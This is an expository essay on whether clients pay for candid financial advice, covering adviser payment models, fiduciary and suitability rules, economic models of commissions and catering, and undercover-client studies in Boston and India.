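# Whether clients pay for candid advice: evidence from financial advisory markets

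## How financial advice is paid for, and what candid advice would be

Financial advisers help people decide how much to save, what to invest in and when to make no changes. In *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, a review of the research, Reuter and Schoar (2024) report that more than 600,000 people in the United States were registered to sell investments in 2022, and that 53% of households in one national survey had sought some kind of financial advice in the previous five years. Many of these clients believe things about investing that the evidence contradicts. Their advisers are well placed to tell them so, but the question is whether clients would pay for that.

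Whether clients pay for candid advice matters for artificial intelligence because an assistant that only obeys will carry out its user's mistakes. One proposed remedy is AI that challenges its user, but someone would have to want this enough to pay for it.

Candid advice means telling clients what the adviser has good reason to believe is true and useful, even when it contradicts the clients or costs the adviser income. How much income it costs depends on who pays the adviser and for what.

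### Four ways to pay an adviser

In the oldest arrangement, the maker of a product pays the adviser a commission when a client buys or holds the product. The client ultimately funds this commission through a charge on the purchase or through the fund's yearly costs. The alternative is fee-only advice, where only the client pays the adviser, either a percentage of assets each year or an hourly or fixed fee.

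Suppose a client with $100,000 buys the Growth Fund of America, a large stock fund run by the American firm Capital Group. It is an active fund, so its managers pick investments to try to beat the market, whereas an index fund holds the whole market at low cost. The fund comes in several share classes, which differ mainly in how the person who sells them is paid.

A client who invests $100,000 in Class A shares pays an upfront charge of 3.50%, or $3,500, according to Capital Group's *Share Class Pricing*. The adviser's firm receives $2,750 of that, plus 0.25% of the balance every year, according to Capital Group's *Financial Professional Compensation*. Capital Group's *The Growth Fund of America Summary Prospectus* (2024) lists the fund's annual expenses, which include that yearly payment, as 0.61%.

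Class C shares have no upfront sales charge, which makes them look cheaper, but the client pays 1.36% a year, most of it for distribution and service, until the shares convert to Class A after eight years. The adviser's firm still gets $1,000 at the sale.

An adviser who charges a percentage of assets would use Class F-2, which pays no commission and costs 0.40% a year. The client then pays the adviser separately. *RIA financial planning fees vs. financial advisors*, a survey by Envestnet, which sells software to advisers, puts the average fee at 0.94% a year for registered investment advisers and 1.01% for others.

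The last client pays by the hour. SmartAsset reports that the median rate was $300 in 2024. Suppose the client takes six hours of advice at the start and two hours in each later year, and buys Class F-1 shares of the fund on their own through an online platform, at 0.67% a year.

| Arrangement | Client's cost, first year | Client's cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission at purchase (Class A) | $4,100 | $10,900 |
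| Continuing commission (Class C) | $1,400 | $14,300 |
| 1% of assets a year, plus the fund (Class F-2) | $1,400 | $16,800 |
| Hourly fee, plus the fund (Class F-1) | $2,500 | $15,500 |

These sums cover adviser and fund together, rounded to the nearest hundred. They follow the prospectus in assuming 5% growth a year before costs and charges that stay put. (By March 2026 they had slipped slightly, to 0.59% for Class A and 1.35% for Class C, according to Capital Group's *Quarterly statistical update* (2026).)

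The commission is cheapest over ten years for a client who buys one fund and keeps it. A client who switched to another company's fund after five years might pay a second entry charge, and the adviser's firm would collect a second commission.

Suppose the best advice is to buy an index fund instead. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li 2026), published by the fund industry's trade body, reports that the average index stock fund in the United States cost 0.05% in 2025, against 0.64% for the average active one. The hourly client's fund costs over the decade would fall from about $8,300 to about $600. That saving exceeds the adviser's bill of $7,200, and the adviser loses nothing by recommending the index fund. The commission adviser immediately gives up $2,750 if the index fund pays no commission. The adviser who charges a percentage has no reason to prefer one fund to another,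 but loses about $1,000 a year if the client withdraws the $100,000 to pay off a mortgage, even when that is better for the client. So a percentage fee removes the conflict of interest (a situation in which the adviser earns more from advice that is worse for the client) over which fund to buy, but not over whether to invest or repay debt. The hourly adviser also has a conflict, because extra meetings bring in more fees.

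American financial advisers have largely moved to charging a percentage of the assets they manage. These asset-based fees now make up 72.4% of advisers' pay and commissions 23%, according to Cerulli's *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models*. Many advisers also offer hourly or fixed fees, usually in addition to a percentage fee. Among advisers registered with the federal regulator, 49.9% offered hourly fees, fixed fees or both in 2024, and 95.5% offered a percentage fee, according to InvestmentNews' *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* (2025).

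### What the law asks of advisers

A suitability rule legally requires an adviser to find out about the client's circumstances and recommend only products that fit them. The European Union introduced such a rule in November 2007. The rule is easy to satisfy. For a 40-year-old saving for retirement, a stock fund that charges 0.64% a year and one that charges 0.05% are both suitable, and the adviser may recommend whichever pays the adviser more.

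A fiduciary duty is stricter and requires the adviser to act in the client's interest. American investment advisers owe this duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), divides the duty into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest. Loyalty means eliminating conflicts of interest or disclosing them fully, so a fiduciary may keep a conflict if the client is told about it. Brokers, who are traditionally paid by commission, come under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* (2021) explains that they too must address their conflicts when they make a recommendation, by disclosing, mitigating and eliminating them.

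Neither standard requires clients to follow the advice they receive. A fiduciary who tells a client to sell a favourite stock has done what the law requires but may still lose the account.

### Common mistakes, and a yardstick for advice

Researchers keep finding the same few errors in private investors' accounts. One is return chasing, which means buying what has recently risen in the expectation that it will keep rising. Another is holding too few investments. Typically, an employee keeps a large part of their savings in the employer's shares and stands to lose both job and savings if the firm fails. Home bias is a milder version, in which the investor owns many companies but nearly all are in one country. A third error is trading too often. Barber and Odean found in 2000 that customers of a brokerage traded too much and earned significantly less than they would have by buying and holding.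 *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar, 2010) cites this result alongside evidence that investors also trade too little. In one older study, the median household never adjusted its retirement portfolio, although age and market movements gave it good reason to.

Researchers judge these errors against a simple standard, a diversified portfolio at low cost, which in practice usually means index funds and some bonds. Spreading money over many companies removes the risk peculiar to any one of them, and investors earn no reliable reward for bearing that risk. The case for low cost is close to arithmetic. All investors together own the market, so on average they earn its return before costs, and those who pay more end up with less after costs. Some active funds do better than index funds, but the client has to pick them in advance. At the average charges that Li reports,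 $100,000 growing at 5% a year before costs would become about $426,000 after thirty years in an index fund and about $360,000 in an active one.

Researchers can also measure portfolios against this standard. In a 2015 study of Dutch households, von Gaudecker compared each household's portfolio with the best available one of equal risk and counted the difference in return as the household's loss.

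Its biggest limit, though, is that it ignores what clients would have done without advice. Reuter and Schoar stress that clients can receive and follow conflicted advice without being harmed by it. Their best example is a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities, which Chalmers and Reuter studied in 2020. Members who chose a provider that offered meetings with brokers ended up in more expensive funds. They also took far more stock market risk than similar members without a broker, and so stood to earn more over a working life. Part of the reason was that many of the others had left their money in the default option, a money market fund, which is close to cash. The brokers look bad compared with an index fund, but they may have been worth their fees to clients who would otherwise have held cash. The alternative to using a broker later improved, though the brokers' advice had not become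 any worse. The plan gave new members a target date fund, a ready-made mix that shifts from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches. These funds carried about as much market risk as the brokers' portfolios and earned more after fees.

The right portfolio also varies from person to person. Someone with an insecure job or poor health may need a portfolio quite different from the market, and researchers usually cannot see those facts even when the adviser can. They also cannot tell from a portfolio whether the adviser helped with taxes or debts, or talked the client out of selling in a crash.

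Finally, candour is hard to observe. When an adviser recommends a perfect portfolio to a client who already wanted it, the recommendation does not show whether the adviser would have objected to a bad choice. Evidence of candour has to come from cases where the client arrives with a mistaken view.

### Four explanations for missing candour

When an adviser leaves such a view uncorrected, there are at least four possible reasons, and each should leave different traces.

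If conflicts of interest cause bad advice, advisers should make the errors that earn them money. Mullainathan and colleagues tested this by sending trained people to advisers, posing as clients with different faulty portfolios. A self-interested adviser should humour a client who chases returns, because that client will keep trading and each trade can earn a fee. The same adviser should correct a client who holds too much of an employer's stock, because selling it and reinvesting the money also earns a fee. The undercover clients met roughly this pattern, along with some flattery. If conflicts of interest are to blame, advice should also change when advisers' pay changes, and advisers should invest their own money differently from their clients' money.

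Catering means fitting advice to what the client already believes or wants, in order to win or keep the client. If advisers cater, their advice should change with the client's stated opinions even when their pay stays the same. The strongest evidence would be an adviser who agrees with a client when disagreeing would have earned a larger commission, because conflict of interest cannot explain that choice, at least within a single meeting.

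Some advisers may share their clients' errors and recommend expensive active funds because they think those funds are good. If so, the advisers' own accounts should contain the same mistakes. Changing how these advisers are paid would do little to change their advice, since they already believe it is right.

The fourth possibility is that clients cannot tell good advice from bad. If so, they should stay with poor advisers about as readily as with good ones, and pay them as much. Reuter and Schoar point out that better advisers may then get no reward for being better. Mullainathan and colleagues go further and suggest that even well-meaning advisers might have to drop low-cost funds to stay in business. Their example is Vanguard, which offered the first index funds. In their account, it had to rely less on low-cost funds because investors were susceptible to advertising for expensive ones.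 If this explanation is right, teaching clients to recognize good advice should send business to the advisers who give it.

Real markets will mix these, and a single fact often fits several. For example, brokers in the United States sell few index funds. This could be because brokers earn little from selling them, because clients ask for active funds, or both.

Whether payment by the client would help depends on which explanation matters most. If commissions are the problem, a client who pays the adviser directly should get more candid advice. If advisers are catering to clients' mistaken beliefs, direct payment might make things worse, since the mistaken client would then control all of the adviser's income. If advisers share those beliefs, they need better training, whoever pays them. And if clients cannot recognise good advice, candid advisers could exist but be unable to charge more than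 others.

### Wanting, choosing, paying, following, benefiting

Evidence about demand for candid advice is easy to misread because five different things can be mistaken for such demand. People may say they want candid advice, choose a candid adviser when an agreeable one is also available, pay for the advice, follow it, and benefit from it, but none of these guarantees the next.

Surveys mostly measure what clients want. Cerulli's *Affluent Investors Largely Favor Fee-Based Planning* reports that 36% of affluent investors prefer to pay through asset-based or similar fees, and 33% say they pay an asset-based fee. The figures are close, but they may not describe the same people. They also concern only the form of payment, and an investor who prefers a percentage fee can still dislike being contradicted.

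Payments are better evidence of what clients value than survey answers, but one fee can cover several services. A client who pays 1% a year gets portfolio management, paperwork, perhaps tax planning and someone to ring when markets fall, and the fee does not show which of these the client values. Some clients are hardly buying advice at all. Calcagno and Monticone (2015) found in Italian survey data that people who know more about finance tend to seek advice they can act on themselves, while people who know less tend to hand the whole job over. Clients who do so may never hear the adviser disagree with them.

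A client can pay for advice to sell a stock and keep the stock anyway, so paying for advice is different from following it. Benefit is the hardest of the five to observe, partly because the results of retirement advice take decades to arrive. In the meantime, luck can easily mislead everyone. A client who follows good, candid advice to sell half of a concentrated holding ends up poorer for it if the shares then double.

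## Economic models of commissions, trust and agreeable advice

Economists have modeled several of these explanations. In each model, they assume one cause of bad advice and work out how advisers and clients would then behave. The models show which changes should remove the bias and which should leave it in place, but they cannot show how common each cause is.

### How a commission bends advice

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models a client who must choose between two products, A and B. One suits the client better, and only the adviser has information about which. The adviser privately estimates the probability q that it is A. Each product's maker pays the adviser a commission if the client buys it, fA for A and fB for B. The adviser also values a suitable sale more than an unsuitable one, by an amount w.

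Leaving out what is the same either way, recommending A brings the adviser fA plus, on average, qw. Recommending B brings fB plus (1 − q)w. So the adviser recommends A when

fA + qw ≥ fB + (1 − q)w,

which rearranges to

q ≥ 1/2 − (fA − fB)/(2w).

Suppose product A pays the adviser a commission 2 higher than product B does, and w is 10. The threshold for recommending A is 1/2 − 2/20, or 0.4. An adviser who thinks A has a 45% chance of being the better product therefore recommends it, even though B is more likely to be better. If the chance is 35%, the adviser recommends B and gives up the extra commission.

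The harm depends heavily on w. Suppose every value of q is equally common among clients. An unbiased adviser would give 75% of them the right product, and an adviser with a threshold of 0.4 gives it to 74%. The loss is small because the adviser misleads only clients for whom the two products were almost equally likely to be right. If w falls to 4, the threshold drops to 0.25 and about 69% get the right product. If w falls to 2, the adviser recommends A to everyone and is right half the time.

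Only the difference between the commissions affects the advice. An adviser who earns the same commission on two products is impartial between them, however large the commission, although clients still pay for it through higher prices. The bias is likely to be worse when the alternative is to buy nothing, because advisers rarely earn a commission on that.

Commissions can be useful in this model. If A costs less to produce than B, its maker earns more on each sale and can afford a larger commission, so advisers steer more clients to the product that uses fewer resources. Mandatory disclosure lowers commissions, because a maker known to pay a higher commission must cut its price to win over suspicious clients. But it lowers the low-cost maker's commission most. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that disclosure can do harm when advisers care a lot about suitability and does good when they care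 little.

That conclusion counts lower production costs as a gain, even though the makers in the model keep the savings by charging as much as clients will pay. It also fits index funds poorly, because their makers compete by charging very low fees and have almost nothing left for commissions.

### Why clients pay through the product

Clients could avoid this bias by paying the adviser themselves, but many do not. To explain why, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, distinguish wary clients from naive ones. Wary clients trust the advice less when the product's price is high, because they realise that a high price leaves room for a hidden commission. Naive clients believe the advice is impartial whatever the price.

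In this model, B is a basic alternative that pays no commission, such as a savings account. For simplicity, A costs nothing to make, and its maker sets the price. The adviser may charge a fee for advice. The maker and the adviser split their joint profits through a side payment, so both are best served when the maker passes on the whole price of A to the adviser as commission.

Suppose the right product is worth $100 more to the client than the wrong one, w is also $100, and all values of q are again equally likely. Unbiased advice raises the client's chance of getting the right product from 50% to 75%, so it is worth $25. The two kinds of client then end up with different deals:

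| | Wary client | What a naive client expects | What a naive client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for advice | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| Price of A | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Chance that the adviser recommends A | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Average payment | $25 | $25 | $37.50 |
| Value of the advice | $25 | $25 | $18.75 |

When the client is wary, the most profitable arrangement is also the honest one, in which the adviser charges a fee and takes no commission. Raising the price of A would make the client doubt the advice and pay less for it.

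With a naive client, the adviser does better by not charging for advice. The client expects to need A half the time, and so expects to pay $25 on average when A is priced at $50. But the $50 commission lowers the adviser's threshold to 0.25, so the adviser recommends A three times in four. The client therefore pays more than expected, and the advice is worth less. The maker and adviser gain overall, even after subtracting what the extra unsuitable sales cost the adviser.

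Competition only partly fixes this. It pushes down the price of A and therefore the commission, so naive clients lose less. But an honest rival has to charge a visible fee for advice that naive clients think they already get free. The rival could teach them about commissions, but firms as a group earn more while clients stay naive, so no firm has much reason to do so. Wary clients protect naive ones only if there are many wary clients and firms must make everyone the same offer. If firms can offer both contracts, wary clients pay the fee and naive ones can still end up with the "free" advice.

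There is some evidence that many clients are naive in this sense. Inderst and Ottaviani cite Chater, Inderst and Huck's survey of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought financial products. More than half thought advisers, or even the staff of a firm selling its own products, gave completely independent advice. Only around 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid a direct fee.

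Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer (2010), in *Trading on Advice*, studied 368 clients of a large German bank. Clients who saw less of a conflict of interest relied more on their advisers. Those who relied heavily on advice brought the bank over 20% more revenue from their trades and bought more of the products it was promoting. This fits the model, although it does not show that these clients would have done better without advice.

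Even people who are not naive may avoid fees because they dislike sure losses. A fee is a sure loss, whereas a client pays a commission only after deciding to buy something. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, mention an online experiment in which about a third of the subjects behaved as if they had this dislike. A client who refuses to pay $300 an hour may therefore have no objection to candour.

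### When a ban makes advice worse

Several countries, including the United Kingdom, have banned commissions on retail investments. In the fee model, a ban helps naive clients because it forces advisers to charge openly and removes the bias. But it can do harm if clients are already wary and the adviser has to work to find out what suits them.

Suppose a specialised product A suits only 30% of clients, B suits the rest, and w is 10 for the adviser. Without any research, the adviser can recommend B to everyone and be right 70% of the time. Research would show which product suits each client, and that would be worth 3 to the adviser (30% of 10). If the time and trouble of doing it amount to 3.5, the adviser skips it.

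With a commission of 4 on A, the adviser expects 7 from either recommendation without research and 11.2 with research. The research is therefore worth 4.2 to the adviser, who does it, and every client gets the right product. A commission of 10 would prevent this, because the adviser could recommend A to everybody and would gain nothing from research.

This example is extreme because the research gives a certain answer, but Inderst and Ottaviani show that the point also holds when the answer is uncertain. A small commission distorts advice only in close calls, where little is at stake, but it can noticeably increase the adviser's effort. An hourly fee is an imperfect substitute because a client who can verify the hours still cannot easily see how hard the adviser looked.

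It is a weak defence of commissions on ordinary funds, though, because an adviser needs little research to recommend a cheap, diversified one.

Chang and Szydlowski are more neutral about bans in *The Market for Conflicted Advice* (2020). Advisers in their model have conflicts of interest and compete for clients by offering better information. A ban improves the information but leaves clients no better off overall, because other losses offset the gain in accuracy. Financial education for the least informed clients works better and also benefits the other clients. The model also reproduces the common finding that people who invest through advisers earn lower average returns, so lower returns alone do not show that clients chose their advisers foolishly.

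### Salespeople who have to find their own clients

The advisers in these models wait for clients to arrive. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, instead consider an employee who must both find clients and advise them. The firm cannot see how hard the employee searches, so it pays a commission on each sale.

More competition for clients can make advice worse by raising the commission an employee gives up when telling an unsuitable client not to buy. Suppose each approach to a possible client takes $20 worth of effort, one approach in ten finds someone interested, and the product suits half of those people. An employee who sells only to suitable clients needs a commission of $400 a sale to break even, and gives up that $400 by advising an unsuitable client against buying. If rivals crowd the market and only one approach in twenty finds someone interested, the commission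 has to rise to $800, and the employee gives up twice as much by being candid.

Firms have reasons to want honest advice, since clients may sue, and they pay less for products from a firm they distrust. A firm can reduce its advisers' temptation to missell by taking back the commission when a client complains or cancels. But good advice is still costly to enforce, so firms tolerate some misselling. Inderst and Ottaviani find that even an industry body able to enforce a standard on its members would set it below the level that is best for clients and firms together.

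### Trust, and why managers cater to fashion

In all these models the client has no firm opinion about which investment is best, so the adviser has nothing to agree with, but many real clients do have opinions. In *How to Make the Market for Financial Advice Work*, Hackethal and Inderst (2012) point out that a client who wants tips on hot stocks may leave an adviser who explains diversification instead.

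*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) models this kind of catering, which it calls pandering. It compares financial advisers to doctors. In the model, clients know little about investing and are too anxious to take risks alone, so without help they leave their money in the bank. A manager they trust makes the same risk easier to bear. This trust comes from personal contact, familiarity and advertising, not from past returns.

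In the model, clients weigh their expected return against the variance of their portfolio, multiplied by a/2, where a measures their anxiety. The share of their savings that they put into a risky investment is then

x = (R − f)/(a × variance),

where R is the investment's expected return above cash and f is the manager's fee. Suppose stocks return 6% more than cash and typically swing by 20% a year, which means a variance of 0.04. With a fee of 1% and a equal to 2.5, a client puts half their savings into stocks. With a less trusted manager, for whom a is 5, the same client would invest only a quarter.

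Two managers compete on fees, but their fees do not fall to cost, because a client who moves to a less trusted manager becomes more anxious. The fee settles at

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2,

where θ runs from 0, when clients trust both managers equally, to 1, when trust differs most. With θ at 0.5 and R at 6%, the fee is 1%, about what American advisers charge. The client earns 1% less than the stock market but 5% more than cash on the money invested. So an expensive manager with no special skill can still leave clients better off, much as the Oregon brokers did for savers who might otherwise have held cash.

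Someone who would have been comfortable buying an index fund without an adviser pays the fee for no benefit. Gennaioli and colleagues also count reduced anxiety as a benefit, although they accept that clients may misplace their trust.

In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested the trust part of Gennaioli and colleagues' model in a laboratory. Participants first played a game that showed how much money each manager would return when trusted with it. They then took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers, even when those managers charged more. This supports the model only partly, because the game measured whether managers would return other people's money, whereas Gennaioli and colleagues are mainly interested in the comfort investors get from having a manager they trust.

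Trust becomes a problem when clients are wrong about returns. Suppose technology shares and duller shares are equally risky, but technology shares have been rising. Clients expect technology shares to beat cash by 8% and the duller shares to beat it by 4%. The managers know that the true expected returns are the reverse.

The fee depends on the return that clients expect, because they think they are paying for that return. If clients expect a technology fund to return twice as much as a dull one, a manager can charge twice the fee, and clients put in twice as much money. The technology fund then brings in four times the revenue, so a manager who refused to offer it would keep only a fifth of the fee income from offering both. In general, the manager's profit on an investment rises with the square of the return that clients expect.

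In this example, the client pays the manager's whole fee and nobody pays a commission. The manager still agrees with the client, because an enthusiastic client invests more and accepts a higher fee, so banning commissions would not change this.

The same arithmetic suggests that advisers who charge a percentage of assets should be quite willing to correct clients who are too gloomy. Talking a frightened client out of selling in a crash protects the adviser's fee as well as the client's savings. The adviser does not have this incentive to be candid during a bubble.

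A manager who resists the fashion might still attract more money eventually by earning better returns. Gennaioli and colleagues add a second period to their model to allow for this. Clients now treat unexpectedly good returns as partly a sign of skill and give managers who seem skilled more to invest.

If clients trust both managers equally, competition has already removed the profit from catering, so at least one manager would lose no profit by going against the crowd. But if clients never leave their favourite manager, catering can be more profitable. With the beliefs in the example above, a manager who values the next period's profit as much as this one's earns more by catering whenever the variance due to luck is more than twice the variance in skill. Over a year or so in the stock market, the variance due to luck is probably far above that threshold.

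Gennaioli and colleagues could fully solve the model only for these two extremes, and most clients are presumably somewhere in between. Their real-world example is the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when some managers who had specialised in cheap, unfashionable shares began buying technology shares and called it "growth at the right price".

### Looking accurate to someone who is wrong

An adviser with no commission to earn or fashionable fund to sell may still lean towards the client's opinion just to look competent. Gentzkow and Shapiro made this argument about news organisations in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), and it applies equally to advisers.

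A client usually cannot observe directly whether an adviser is any good. A client who is fairly sure of something will think a good adviser would probably confirm it, so an adviser who contradicts the client looks more likely to be a bad one. This inference is correct given what the client believes, and it does not require the client to be vain or stubborn.

Suppose a client thinks there is a 70% chance that an investment is sound. Half of all advisers are experts who always know the truth, and the other half are ordinary advisers who are right 80% of the time. Experts call the investment sound 70% of the time, and ordinary advisers who report honestly do so 62% of the time. The client puts the chance that the adviser is an expert at 53% after hearing that the investment is sound, and at 44% after hearing that it is unsound.

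If the client's 70% confidence that the investment is sound is a fair starting point, an ordinary adviser whose research indicates otherwise should think there is a 63% chance that it is unsound. The adviser would still look better by calling it sound.

Quick feedback can make honesty the better choice for the adviser. If the client always learns the truth before deciding whether to return, a mistake reveals that the adviser is no expert. In this example, the adviser then expects an average reputation of 35% from an honest report, against 20% from a dishonest one. Honesty gives the better expected reputation once the chance of such feedback exceeds about 38%. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, but a pension adviser may retire before the results of the advice are known. Rival sources can also encourage honesty if one is likely to expose another's mistakes.

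### When candour survives

Visible results help candid advisers in several of these models, but investment returns seldom show in time whether advice was good. For long contracts such as life insurance, a right to cancel can partly serve the same purpose. Clients who discover that a policy does not suit them can leave and recover some of their money, so bad advice costs the seller money. Inderst and Ottaviani suggest that the law should set a minimum right to cancel, because naive clients who believe the sales talk do not expect to need this right and will not pay for it.

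Liability raises w, the cost to the adviser of an unsuitable sale. In the first example above, doubling w from 10 to 20 moves the threshold from 0.4 to 0.45, closer to the unbiased 0.5. British financial firms paid £12 billion in compensation after a review of private pension sales in 1994, according to Inderst and Ottaviani. But liability works best against bad sales. If an adviser says nothing while a client holds on to a favourite stock, there is no sale, and a court would probably find it harder to blame the adviser for the loss.

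Repeat business can make advice better or worse. An adviser who hopes to keep a client for years has more to lose from a bad recommendation. Yet in *Money Doctors*, managers can most safely humour loyal clients, because those clients stay after poor results. The threat of leaving improves advice only if clients leave because the advice is bad. Clients who rate advisers by how much the advisers agree with them would drive out the candid ones.

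In the fee model, sophisticated clients get better advice because they understand how commissions influence it. That knowledge does little to protect them from catering, because a client can understand exactly how an adviser is paid and still expect too much from technology shares. The audience in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model reasons perfectly and still gets slanted reports. Clients would be better protected from catering if they were less sure of their own views. If the client in the example had started out at 50% instead of 70%, neither answer would have affected the adviser's reputation, and the adviser would have lost nothing by being honest.

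## Undercover client studies of what advisers say

Researchers can use an audit study to test whether advisers correct clients' mistakes. They train people to pose as clients, give each of them a portfolio or an opinion, and have them record what advisers say. The researchers assign the mistakes in these portfolios and opinions at random, so a consistent difference in the advice should come from the mistake itself and not from the sort of person who usually makes it.

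### Four portfolios in Boston

Mullainathan and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind. Their undercover clients made 284 visits to advisers around Boston between April and August 2008, presenting one of four portfolios at each visit. One type of client, the return chaser, had 30% in a sector that had recently done well and asked about putting a large share into such sectors. Another had 30% in their employer's stock and asked about holding a lot of it. A third had a diversified portfolio of index funds and asked what the adviser thought of them. The fourth, the control, held only cash and bank deposits and asked for general advice.

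The adviser could earn money from extra trades both by humouring the client who chased returns and by correcting the client who held employer stock. The client with index funds had made no mistake, but those funds paid the adviser little or nothing, so the adviser stood to earn more by talking the client out of them.

Advisers encouraged clients to invest more in their existing strategy in 19.4% of visits by return chasers, 9.7% of visits by clients with employer stock, and 2.4% of visits by clients with index funds. They urged a change of strategy in 59.2% of visits by return chasers and 85.4% of visits by clients with index funds. Overall, they suggested active funds in about half of visits and index funds in about 7.5%.

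In this study, advisers told three in five of the return chasers to change course and reinforced the error of about one in five. Some of the advice to change was presumably a pitch for a different active fund. The study is usually cited as proof that advisers reinforce their clients' errors when it pays, but that describes only the smaller group. Advisers were willing to contradict clients, and did so most often when the client was right. A client who simply wanted to hear some disagreement could have got it for free in most of these offices.

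This fits poorly with the idea that advisers mainly cater to clients. A catering adviser should have praised index funds to a client who already owned them and had just asked about them. Mullainathan and colleagues did find catering, but mainly in the advisers' first reactions. Advisers tended to support whatever the client was doing and then recommend something else. The flattery seems to have made clients more receptive to the sales pitch without changing its content.

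Telling self-interest from honest error is harder. An honest adviser would also worry more about employer stock than about a fashionable sector, because the client could lose both job and savings if the employer failed. The tougher line on employer stock is therefore weak evidence of self-interest. The advice to drop index funds is stronger evidence, since it made a good portfolio more expensive. But an adviser who sincerely believes in active funds would give the same advice, and an undercover client can't tell the two kinds of adviser apart. How advisers invest their own money is a better guide to whether they believe their advice.

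In about 30% of visits, the adviser would not give specific advice until the client had moved money to the firm. These clients have to choose an adviser before hearing the advice, which makes it harder for advisers to win clients by giving better advice than their competitors.

### The larger sample, and whether these were really advisers

*Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025), a presentation to alumni of the MIT business school, reports a later, larger sample from the same researchers. It covers 456 visits in the Boston and New York areas and probably includes the original ones, so it is not an independent check. The results are similar. Advisers encouraged more of the current strategy in 13% of visits and urged a change in 67%. They recommended active funds in 50% and index funds in 10%.

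After 70% of the visits, the shoppers, whom the researchers had trained, would have gone back to the same adviser with their own money, even though advisers seldom mentioned the cheapest sensible investment. This fits the explanation that clients cannot recognise good advice, although the shoppers may have been rating manners or effort. Advisers asked about the client's age, job and income in roughly 80% of visits or more, and brought up fees unprompted in 60%.

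Financial planners have objected that the Boston study tested salespeople rather than real advisers, so its findings show only how salespeople behave. Nearly all of those tested worked for banks and retail brokerages, and few if any were registered investment advisers with a fiduciary duty. The researchers had left out independent advisers because they considered them too expensive for clients with accounts of this size.

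Schoar reports that the effects were stronger for brokers than for fiduciary advisers, so the Boston figures probably make the profession as a whole look worse than it is. But we would also expect that difference if pay influences advice. And a household with $50,000 to invest is quite likely to end up talking to a broker or someone at its bank, whatever that person's job title.

Account size made little difference within the range the study covered. Some shoppers had about $50,000 and others about $100,000. In the smaller accounts, advisers were 52 percentage points more likely to discourage a shopper's existing strategy when it was index funds than when it was return chasing. In the larger accounts, the difference was 48 points. Clients with $5 million might get different treatment, but the study did not include accounts that large.

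The Boston study did not include fee-only advisers, which is a bigger gap for judging whether people pay for candour. Clients who badly wanted candid advice in 2008 could have paid a fee-only adviser by the hour. The study describes the advice people got from other advisers.

The study also ended early, which left some of the groups small. The percentages fit a sample of about 103 return chasers, 62 clients with employer stock and 41 with index funds. If so, advisers encouraged only one index client (2.4%) to continue. The difference between 59.2% and 85.4% is too large to be chance, but the one between 19.4% and 9.7% is less certain. Advisers might also have been more indulgent towards return chasers in a boom, whereas share prices were already falling in the summer of 2008.

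### Insurance agents in India

In the Boston design, each client's portfolio implied both a belief and a need. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, varied the two independently when they sent shoppers to life insurance agents in the Indian cities of Chennai and Ahmedabad.

The choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings. Whole life was a much worse deal. A 35-year-old man could get 500,000 rupees of cover (then about $10,000) from one popular whole life policy by paying 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, and he would receive about 878,000 rupees if he survived to 60. Term insurance for the same amount cost 2,767 rupees a year. If he bought that and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, he would have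 about 1.32 million rupees at 60, and his family would have been better protected throughout.

Agents had a financial incentive to sell the expensive policy. Commissions varied, but one bank that sold insurance had ceilings of 35% of the first year's premium for policies with savings and 25% for term insurance. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the expensive policy and about 700 from the term policy.

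In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a policy that combined insurance with savings. The researchers then had the shoppers say explicitly that they wanted insurance cover and would rather save in a bank. In 60 visits with that script, only 9% of agents recommended term insurance alone.

The main experiment had 557 visits. About half of the clients said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which called for term insurance. The others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, which might justify whole life insurance because it penalises people who stop paying. Each client also said they had heard good things about one of the two products from a friend or another agent. The table shows how often the agent's recommendation included any term insurance.

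| What the client needed | What the client had heard was good | Heard it from a friend | Heard it from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Term | 25% | 26% |
| Term | Whole life | 9% | 19% |
| Whole life | Term | 12% | 12% |
| Whole life | Whole life | 3% | 1% |

Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance when clients said they believed in it, and about 12 points more likely when clients really needed it. Clients' stated beliefs therefore influenced recommendations about as much as their needs did.

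The clients in the third row could plausibly use whole life insurance, which paid the agent much more than term insurance, so the agent could earn more by correcting them. Yet agents offered them term insurance in 12% of visits, compared with about 2% when the client already favoured whole life. A conflict of interest cannot explain this difference, and Anagol and colleagues conclude that agents expect to lose the sale if they contradict the customer.

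Commissions largely determined how often agents recommended term insurance, and catering to clients' beliefs changed that rate by only a few percentage points. In the same row, 88% of agents recommended no term insurance to someone who had just said it was a good product. Even when clients needed term insurance and asked about it, about three-quarters of agents left it out. Catering also cost agents little, because they usually added a small term policy to a whole life policy instead of replacing it. A client's belief in term insurance made agents only about 2 percentage points more likely to recommend it alone.

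An agent might also take a remark about term insurance as a clue to what the client really needs, and so reasonably follow it. Anagol and colleagues doubt this because agents responded just as strongly when the remark contradicted the client's stated needs. That seems right, but there were so few recommendations of term insurance in any group that the test is not very sensitive.

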